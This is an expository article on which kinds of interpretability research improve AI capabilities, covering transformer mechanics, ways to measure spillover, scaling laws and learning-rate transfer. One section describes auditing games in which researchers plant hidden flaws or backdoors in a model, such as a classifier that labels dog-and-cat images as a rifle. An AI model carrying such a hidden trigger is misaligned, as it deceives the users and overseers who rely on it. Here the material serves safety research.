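# Which Kinds of Interpretability Research Do Most to Improve AI Capabilities

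## Interpretability research and the worry about capability spillover

Interpretability research studies what neural networks have learned and how they turn inputs into outputs. Many interpretability researchers want to make AI safer, since developers who know why a model behaves as it does are more likely to catch a dangerous flaw before release. The same knowledge can also help developers build stronger or cheaper models. Capability spillover occurs when research done for another purpose improves what AI systems can do or lowers their cost.

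AI safety researchers have argued for years over how much interpretability research contributes to AI capabilities. Most of the argument concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and it is hard to follow without knowing roughly what the parts of a transformer do.

### How a transformer works

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

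The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer keeps for each token. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the contributions of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and later layers can use what earlier layers have added to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can separate them, which is one reason transformers are suited to interpretability research.

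Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens using several heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far. This gives each token a score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key, then applies softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then sums the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds it to the current token's residual stream. Softmax weights are always positive and sum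 to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing, which has odd consequences in trained models.

The second part, the feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), handles each token separately. It projects the vector into a space that is typically four times as wide, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and projects back. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe attention as mainly routing information between positions and feed-forward layers as often transforming features and retrieving facts, which is a fair first approximation. Most models also normalize the vector before each part, rescaling it to a standard size so that the numbers stay in a range where training is stable. With *h* for the residual stream, the whole layer comes to two additions:

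h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. An algorithm measures how wrong each prediction was (the loss) and slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers in all those matrices, to reduce the loss. Post-training then adapts the model with curated examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard. In this stage the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the model produces text one token at a time while the system keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. Spillover can occur at any of these points, since a finding might reduce the computing power needed for pretraining, make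 post-training more effective, or make each answer cheaper to generate.

### The kinds of research

Five kinds of research on the insides and the training of these networks matter for the question of spillover.

In circuit analysis, researchers try to work out which components of a network carry out a given computation, and how. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computations, whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the information that flows between them. A typical question is which heads let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues traced that ability, in small models, to what they named induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

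Research on representation reading and steering studies activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and mostly doesn't examine the mechanisms that produced them. To read a property such as honesty, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, on the activations. To steer the model, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations and observes how the output changes. For example, a researcher might test whether a direction in the residual stream makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request.

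Research on training dynamics and scaling examines how networks learn and how the outcome depends on model size, data and settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory of this process that would predict aggregate quantities like the loss without tracking every component. A developer planning a model might ask how the learning rate should change if the layers become ten times wider.

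Efficiency-oriented findings are observations about a network's internal numbers that let engineers run it with less memory or arithmetic. Many concern oddities such as the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a large share of attention although it carries little information. An engineer would want to know which stored keys and values the system can discard without making its answers worse.

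Deception-oriented auditing checks whether a model conceals something, such as an objective that its answers do not reveal or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A typical experiment is the auditing game, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. The post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) describes an early version from OpenAI, where Olah then led an interpretability team. One researcher might alter an image classifier to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

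These categories overlap, partly because circuit analysis and representation reading are methods while efficiency and deception are aims. A probe for lying, for example, is both representation reading and auditing. Circuit analysis also overlaps with the study of training dynamics. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed in a narrow early window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The paper called this abrupt change a potential bridge between interpretability and the study of scaling laws and learning dynamics.

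Specialists also disagree about where the field ends. Barez and colleagues include a chapter on learning dynamics in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that reverse-engineers a network's internal computations. Simon and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as a neighbour of learning mechanics. They write that mechanistic interpretability aims to be the biology of deep learning, and that learning mechanics should aspire to be the physics of deep learning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes two kinds of work within interpretability, reverse engineering and concept-based work such as probing.

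A lot of the relevant research was never called interpretability. In 1991, long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman analysed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. Barez and colleagues now count that work as part of the field's history. People who study outlier activations in order to compress a model generally think of themselves as engineers. Any estimate of spillover therefore depends on what counts as interpretability. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to test causal claims by intervening on them. Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size and data without doing either. A strict definition would therefore exclude them from the comparison, while a loose one would credit interpretability with work that was never meant as interpretability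 research.

### How the worry arose

The idea that interpretability might speed up AI progress predates the public argument about it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written after long exchanges with Olah, says that it probably does. Olah thought this depended on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than automated search can. If they can, capabilities would advance faster, but the field would also shift from trying techniques on benchmarks to deliberate design, which he expected to help safety a good deal. If they can't, neither would happen, though interpretability would still be useful for auditing. He was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

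The worry stayed largely hypothetical for three years. Then, in December 2022, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presented a new language-model architecture designed around test tasks that it credited to Olsson and colleagues, who had justified their work on safety grounds. By the spring of 2023, safety researchers were openly debating whether to publish interpretability findings that could improve capabilities.

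In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) supported interpretability research and thought that openly published capabilities research was a far bigger problem. He guessed that the interpretability field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected it to come across serious capability gains before it became good enough to make a real difference to safety, and thought it would need to start working in private before then. That July, Shovelain and McKernon (2023) also raised a concern in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*.

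### Two intuitions

The worry rests on the common-sense idea that people can more easily improve things they understand. Shovelain and McKernon observe that models nobody understands are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. Better understanding would presumably help with all three. Interpretability researchers often present this as a benefit of their work. Sharkey and colleagues list better inference and better training among the field's goals. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) suggest that interpretability could narrow the range of architectural changes worth trying, saving labour and computing power. They acknowledge that some safety researchers regard performance gains as a "dual use" problem, but argue for counting such gains as a success anyway.

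The way deep learning has advanced counts against this worry. Engineers tried many things, kept what worked, and made it bigger. Simon and colleagues write that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. Orgad and colleagues give much the same account of architecture design. Both groups are arguing for more understanding, so they have some reason to portray current practice as haphazard, but few people who train models would dispute the description. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Marius Mosbach and others, which found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas. Most of the citations do not credit the papers with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

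It is less clear how reassuring that record is. Citations miss whatever companies use without publishing, and an average over thousands of papers can hide a few that mattered a great deal. The field may also have produced few capability gains because it does not yet work very well, in which case its past is a poor guide to what will happen when it does. This is roughly Soares's view. A reader who replied to his post relayed a further argument that tinkering gets more expensive as models grow, so developers who once had no need of insight may start looking for it, and interpretability is an obvious place to look.

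Different kinds of interpretability research may differ enormously in how much they spill over into capabilities, so a single verdict on the field would hide these differences. Simon and colleagues say that theory plays little part in practice, but the same paper names two exceptions. Developers already use scaling laws to decide how to allocate computing power, and they can already transfer settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones. Both exceptions come from the study of training dynamics and scaling, and probing for deception has no obvious counterpart to either.

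The kind of interpretability work being done is also changing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind team has turned from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, away from a complete account of how models work and towards monitoring them for misbehaviour and tracing its causes. If general studies of mechanism spill over more than studies of one safety-relevant property, these moves reduce spillover as a side effect. If they do not, researchers who switch topics to reduce spillover will not succeed.

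Papers, measured gains and released models provide some evidence of which kinds of interpretability research most directly improve AI capabilities. The broader question of whether interpretability is good on balance also depends on how one weighs safer systems against faster progress, which people can disagree about even when they agree on all the facts.

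## How to tell whether a finding improved AI systems, and by how much

An improvement counts as capability spillover only if it results from research that people did for another purpose. A new architecture may resemble an earlier interpretability finding without being influenced by it. Memory savings also don't count if engineers studied the network in order to save memory. Their work still shows what kinds of knowledge developers can use, but it is weaker evidence about how safety research might accidentally improve capabilities.

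Developers apply findings by changing a model's architecture, training or inference. An architecture change alters the layers, for example by adding a component to attention. A training change alters the data, the learning rate or the loss function. An inference change alters how the finished model runs, such as which keys and values it keeps in memory. Developers can try an inference change on a model they already have, but a new architecture usually has to wait for the next pretraining run, and could ruin it.

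Arguments about spillover tend to run four questions together:

- How direct was the path from the finding to the improvement?
- How large was the gain?
- Does the gain survive in models far larger than those in the experiment?
- Would the improvement have come anyway?

The findings whose effects are easiest to trace don't always improve AI systems the most. A precise measurement may lead directly to a one percent improvement, while a loose metaphor may start someone thinking about a much better design. Metaphors from interpretability do spread. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) credits influential interpretability work with the picture of layers reading from and writing to a residual stream. Other effects are too indirect for anyone to trace with much confidence. For example, a reader of the post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* thought that unintended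 gains came mostly from people who see promise in a result, invest in AI and so intensify competition.

### A scale of evidence

Evidence that a finding improved AI systems comes at four levels: a citation, a controlled experiment, adoption and an ablation.

A citation of a finding as the inspiration for a change is the weakest evidence. It shows that the designers knew of the finding and thought it worth mentioning, but not that the finding prompted the change. Designers may find a mechanism to explain a change only after it works, then present the mechanism as the motivation, and an outsider can rarely tell when this has happened.

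Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure influence using a citation graph of 185,384 papers built around the two leading conferences on natural language processing. They used automatic labels to check whether the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability and analysis had drawn heavily on work in that field. According to the labels, 22 had drawn heavily on at least one such paper and the other 28 had not. They concluded that the most influential work cites interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. However, over a third of the papers that drew heavily on the ten most cited interpretability papers proposed new methods. The study is imperfect evidence on spillover because it counts any work that seeks a deeper understanding of language systems, including studies of behaviour alone, and its core sample omits the blog posts where much mechanistic interpretability appears.

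In a controlled experiment, researchers train two models that differ only in the change being tested and compare them. This can show that the change helps at that model size and on those tests, but not that the explanation for the change is right. Published experiments are also a biased sample, because failures mostly go unpublished. If a team tries ten ideas from circuit analysis and writes up only the one that worked, readers will overrate circuit analysis as a source of ideas. The choice of comparison also matters. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, and cite a benchmark on which plain prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better.

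Adoption means documented use of the finding in a model that a developer trained at scale and released. It is better evidence of practical value, since the developer risked an expensive training run on the change. But a released model combines many changes, and a developer may keep one because it seems harmless and nobody wants to pay for the experiment needed to justify removing it. A lack of documentation doesn't show that a finding went unused, because a frontier company may keep its algorithmic innovations secret, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out.

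An ablation removes or alters one component and measures what the model loses. Removing the component shows that it matters, but to tie the gain to a finding, experimenters have to vary the property the finding identifies. Suppose a theory holds that a new layer helps because it gives each token access to its neighbour. Then a different component that provides the same access should produce the same gain, and a component of equal size that doesn't provide it should produce little. Even a perfect ablation can't show whether the finding influenced the design, because a mechanism can be real without the designers having used it to choose the component.

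### Compute-equivalent gain

Papers report gains in units that are hard to compare. One gives a drop in loss, another two extra points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into training compute. Their procedure starts with a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique. The next step is to measure the higher performance that the technique brings at the same *C*, and then to estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the technique would need to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio:

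CEG = C′ / C

Suppose a change lets a model reach the same score with 30% fewer training tokens but makes each training step take 3% more compute. Total compute is roughly the number of steps times the compute per step, so at a fixed batch size the new run uses 0.70 × 1.03 = 0.721 times as much compute as the old one. The gain is 1/0.721, or about 1.39, which means a developer without the change would need about 39% more compute to reach the same score.

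This example measures how much compute the change saves in reaching the same score. The procedure above compares systems with and without the change at the same compute, then measures how much extra compute the one without it would need to catch up. Davidson and colleagues note that the two methods give the same number only if the gain doesn't vary with scale.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, much larger than 1.39. But these techniques were applied after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, and the gains often held only on particular benchmarks. For Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers, they estimated that fine-tuning and taking a majority vote over many answers gave a combined gain of about 6 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems and 1,200,000 on a harder set. They considered some of these estimates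 implausibly high. When extra pretraining barely raises a score, any technique that does raise it gets a very large estimated gain. They also warn that researchers may choose tests on which their technique does well, and are more likely to include a comparison with bigger models when the result is favorable.

Compute-equivalent gain also misses most improvements to inference. A change that halves the memory needed to serve a model without affecting its performance has a gain of 1, but a company with millions of users might value it more than a gain of 1.39 in training. Inference improvements should be measured in other units, such as memory or cost per token.

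### Whether the gain survives at scale

Academic researchers usually test ideas on small models, but the worry about spillover is mainly about large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). By this definition, a model trained the old way with compute *C* performs as well as one trained the new way with *C*/*f*(*C*).

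In one set of experiments on a small transformer, most changes to single components brought less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes separating a modern transformer from an LSTM, an older recurrent network, brought a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Multiplying the gains reported in the best interpretability papers will therefore overestimate what interpretability has contributed.

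Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the post-2017 changes to the transformer they tested gave about the same gain at every size. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one, and they extrapolate to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so the larger figures depend on the trend continuing. They also show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline, and can look exponential when measured against one old algorithm but nonexistent against another.

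A gain of 1.39 in a small experiment could grow, stay the same or disappear in a frontier model. Measuring the gain at several scales is much more useful than measuring it carefully at one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past progress may have favoured large scales because developers were scaling up and looked for algorithms that worked well at those scales. If so, researchers who can only afford small runs may well find improvements that suit small runs.

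### Whether it would have come anyway

Orgad and colleagues define an action that follows from interpretability as a decision people would not have made otherwise. This is the right standard, but it is very hard to meet. In the same paper, they say that induction heads directly influenced Mamba, an architecture that carries earlier text forward in a compact state. They cite the Mamba paper for this but give no evidence of what Mamba's designers would have done if they had not known about induction heads.

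The linguist and computer scientist Christopher Potts credits interpretability more freely. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) includes the informal study of attention patterns and outlier values, even when it mixes in intuition and trial and error. On that view, interpretability has contributed to a very long list of advances. This broad definition is defensible for describing what the field is good for, but it is a poor basis for estimating what would change if safety researchers stopped publishing, because engineers would still inspect their models.

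*Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* frames the question as a comparison with what would happen if the researcher didn't publish. Its author guessed that interpretability contributes little to small improvements, because developers can test a tweak faster than anyone can explain it, but was less sure about new architectures. The post also relays a counterexample, that tools for visualizing training often speed up the testing of tweaks.

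When Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but not impossible. Respondents who worked in the field rated its effect lower than the others did. If progress would only have been slower, it is natural to measure a finding's contribution in time. For example, if a finding makes a 1.39-fold gain available six months earlier, developers have that gain for six extra months. Independent discoveries around the same date suggest that the gain would have arrived soon without the finding, as does a design space small enough to search by brute force. If many earlier attempts to solve an obvious problem had failed, the gain would probably have taken longer to arrive.

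### Correlations between safety and capability scores

A statistical approach avoids these case histories. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. With *B* for the table of scores (a row per model, a column per benchmark) and PC₁ for the weights:

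capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then used Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% when the two rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

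| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
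| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Small choices, such as how to measure calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), made a big difference. One common measure of calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and another had a 20.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments about which topics are separate from capability are unreliable, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

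These correlations show whether more capable models tend to do better or worse on a given benchmark. They don't show how much research on a safety problem improves capabilities, so they don't rank research programmes. A team working on jailbreaks, where the correlation is low, could still discover something about attention that every developer wants. The study also leaves out transparency research and trojans (hidden backdoors), where most interpretability work would fall, because they lacked well-established benchmarks.

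Newer measurements partly support this picture but also give reasons for caution. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, though some of the correlations with capability were negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. But benchmarks that shared a scoring format tended to agree more than benchmarks that shared a subject. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation across eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%, so comparing capability with a single safety score would miss much of the variation in safety results.

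Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks for AI agents across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

A more direct test is to report each intervention's effects on safety and capability side by side. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety research should improve the balance between the two. For example, a researcher with a new way to remove backdoors would measure both backdoors and general accuracy in the same model before and after applying the technique. This works well for methods that change a model, such as steering, but it doesn't capture knowledge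 that other people use later. The study of induction heads did not improve any model, so a side-by-side report would not have shown its influence on the architecture that Fu and colleagues designed.

### A hard case: gates

A gate is a set of learned numbers, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a signal to control how much of it passes. LSTMs used gates in 1997, as did many later architectures, including some versions of attention. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers rarely examined what the gates themselves contributed. One earlier design used a gate to select among several expert attention heads. When Qiu and colleagues reduced the number of experts to one, so that there was nothing to select, substantial gains remained. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the gate itself rather than from selecting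 among experts.

They then compared more than 30 variants of gated attention and traced the benefit to two properties of the gate. The evidence that gating helps is good, since it beat alternatives that added as many parameters or more. How much the explanation contributed is much less clear. It can't have led to the invention of gates, which were decades old. It might have helped to settle where in the attention layer to put one, but the comparison would have found the best position even if nobody had understood why it was best. Most of the team worked on Alibaba's Qwen language models, so the research wasn't done for another purpose and doesn't meet the definition of spillover. It was ordinary capabilities research that included a careful study of mechanism. The explanation could still save developers some trial and error on the next design, but showing that would take evidence from that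 design.

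## Scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer and the study of training dynamics

Developers use scaling laws directly in their plans, so it is much easier to show that these laws affect AI systems than to show that an explanation of gates improved any later design. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to a model that is too expensive to test.

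### From a curve to a training plan

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are a model's learned numbers (they left out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions). When data was plentiful and training ran long enough, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^α

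Here *N* is the number of parameters, and the fit gave α ≈ 0.076 and N꜀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters and 1.99 for one with ten billion. The smaller model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 9%, and the larger one about 14%. Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend.

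Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that these returns are poor. The exponent for compute in the 2020 paper is only 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. But Kaplan and colleagues raised the possibility that a small fall in loss may go with a large change in what a model can do.

Developers can also use the formulas to decide how to divide a compute budget. Training compute, *C*, is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *D* is the number of training tokens, so the same budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the data as about *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times larger but trained on only about twice as much data. They also recommended stopping training early, when the loss is still about 10%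 above where it would eventually settle. They estimated that reaching a given loss this way takes 65% less compute than training a smaller model until its loss has almost settled.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that a model's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If that holds generally, developers have less to gain from careful design than from a bigger budget.

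Soon afterwards, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that the advice to favour size over data led to models like GPT-3. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong and that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. *The scaling hypothesis* recounts that Chinchilla substantially outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens. By the 6 × *N* × *D* formula, Chinchilla also took about a third less compute to train.

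Developers had therefore spent about two years making models too large for their training data. This is good evidence that the scaling laws mattered, since developers followed them even where they were wrong.

### Whether the scaling work was safety research

The 2020 paper gives no safety motive in its introduction or discussion. Researchers who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic spoke about motive later. In a conversation among its founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, Chris Olah recalled that the scaling work was part of the safety team Dario Amodei had started at OpenAI, and that the team thought forecasting AI trends would help get people to take safety seriously. Amodei agreed. Kaplan also discussed scaling laws under the heading "AI Safety Risks" in a statement on a US Senate website.

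Amodei gave another reason in the same conversation for making language models bigger. The team wanted to train them on human ratings of their answers, and the existing models weren't smart enough for that to work.

If the team wanted forecasts, stronger models were a side effect and this is a clear case of capability spillover, but if it wanted a model good enough to learn from human ratings, the stronger model was intended. Both accounts are recollections from people with an interest in how others see the work.

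The founders don't deny that the research improved capabilities. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the scaling results helped to justify training GPT-3, and that the team behind those results led the GPT-3 effort. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that the early work on scaling laws "somewhat led to GPT-3".

Some critics in the AI safety community think the research on scaling laws did great harm. They argue that the researchers were doing capabilities research, whatever their reasons, and that publishing the laws drew competitors' attention to scaling. They also reject the defence that someone else would soon have done the same, because Google's leaders didn't commit comparable resources until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022.

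Other researchers would probably have found the equations anyway. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies of how loss falls with data and model size, and mention another paper with similar predictions that appeared after they had finished. The critics have a better case about GPT-3, which took an unusual willingness to spend money on an unproven idea. But their point about Google weakens part of their argument. Google had the money and talent to act on the paper in January 2020 and still held back for almost three years, so publishing the equations can't have been enough to start a race. GPT-3 and ChatGPT probably did more to start one, by showing that the spending was worthwhile.

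By 2023 Anthropic was generally not publishing research that makes language models more efficient, because it didn't want to advance capabilities. A rule for getting a lower loss from a fixed amount of compute would seem to fall under that policy.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A developer also has to choose a learning rate. If it is too high, training becomes unstable and may fail, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly and wastes compute. Developers can try dozens of values on a small model, but *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that they can typically train a frontier model only once at full size.

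Hyperparameter transfer avoids this problem by tuning the settings on a small model and using a known rule to carry them over to a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, explains why copying the learning rate unchanged fails and gives a rule that works.

The explanation starts with a simple network that has one input *x*, *n* hidden units, a list of weights *U* into those units and a list *V* out of them. Its output is (V·U)*x*, where V·U multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Under the usual scheme, the entries of *U* start as random numbers with variance 1, and the entries of *V* with variance 1/*n*. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output starts at a moderate size however wide the network is.

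One training step adds some multiple θ of *U* to *V*, and the same multiple of *V* to *U*. The new output then contains the term

θ(U·U)x

which is large, because U·U is a sum of *n* squares. Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels and the sum comes to about *n*. In a network with 256 hidden units, this term is about 256θ*x*. With 8,192 units it is about 8,192θ*x*, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network makes the wide one blow up. In a small image-classification experiment, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between those two widths.

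Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would solve this problem but cause another. Some parts, such as the vectors that represent individual tokens, change by the same amount per step at any width, so they would hardly learn at a much lower rate.

Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore use the maximal update parametrization (μP), which treats the layers differently. *u-μP* (2024) explains that a parametrization is a rule for changing a network's settings when its width changes. In the simple network, μP starts *V* with a smaller variance of 1/*n*², divides its learning rate by *n*, and multiplies the learning rate for *U* by *n*. The troublesome term then becomes θ(U·U)*x*/*n*, which is about θ*x* at every width.

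For a transformer trained with Adam, a common optimizer, μP makes the learning rate of the hidden weight matrices inversely proportional to the width and keeps that of the token vectors constant. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 therefore divides the hidden matrices' learning rate by 16. μP also divides each attention score by the number of entries in the key, instead of the square root of that number, because queries and keys become correlated during training and the products of their entries no longer cancel when summed.

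### What the rule saves

The largest experiment in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers searched for good hyperparameters on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, and copied them to the large one. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model once. The tuned model beat the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and came close to the 13-billion-parameter version across the full set of benchmarks.

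The paper acknowledges flaws in this comparison. The researchers retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different form of attention. The new model also kept diverging, so they trained it with more precise arithmetic than the baseline. The baseline reached a loss of 2.03 and the μP model reached 1.98, but some of that gap may come from the differences in attention or arithmetic. The smaller experiments are more convincing evidence of transfer. On machine translation and on BERT, an older language model, training diverged when the settings were copied without μP, while copying them with μP gave results that matched or beat published ones.

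μP moved from theory to practice unusually directly. It grew out of earlier mathematics about infinitely wide networks, and the paper describes it as the first major practical application of that theory. The paper shows that a general theory of training can improve capabilities, but nothing in it suggests a safety motive, so it isn't evidence that safety research improves capabilities as a side effect.

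Developers and researchers still use and extend hyperparameter transfer. In April 2025, Meta announced that it had set the learning rates and starting weights of its Llama 4 models with a technique called MetaP, which carries settings across model sizes and amounts of training data. Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues, cited in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026), extended transfer to depth, batch size and length of training. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) applies transfer to large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) applies it to models that combine attention with a more compact form of memory.

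However, μP may not be the best method at large scale. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, call it widely adopted but found that a simpler approach worked better. They trained models of four sizes at several learning rates, and fitted a power law for the best rate:

best learning rate ∝ N^−0.22 × D^−0.35

According to this fit, the best learning rate falls by about 40% when a model has ten times the parameters, and by about 55% when it is trained on ten times the data. The researchers then trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Models trained with the fitted rate did better than those trained with μP on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese, both during training and at the end.

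Zhou and colleagues think this is because the problem μP solves had mostly disappeared in their models. Updates were about the same size in every layer without any special rule, and tuning the learning rate separately for different parts of the network brought no significant gain. This is only one team's implementation of μP, on one family of models. But if they're right, a simple curve fit can replace a good deal of theory about what happens inside the network.

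### The Qwen3.8 refit

The best-documented current case comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token. The team had fitted scaling laws for the learning rate and batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between updates) of earlier Qwen models. For this model, the team changed the architecture and trained most of the weights with Muon, a newer optimizer. Stability tests suggested that the model could tolerate more aggressive settings, so the team fitted the laws again.

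The new fit predicted much larger batches and higher learning rates. The team then tested the two predictions separately, in conditions where a mistake would be easy to see.

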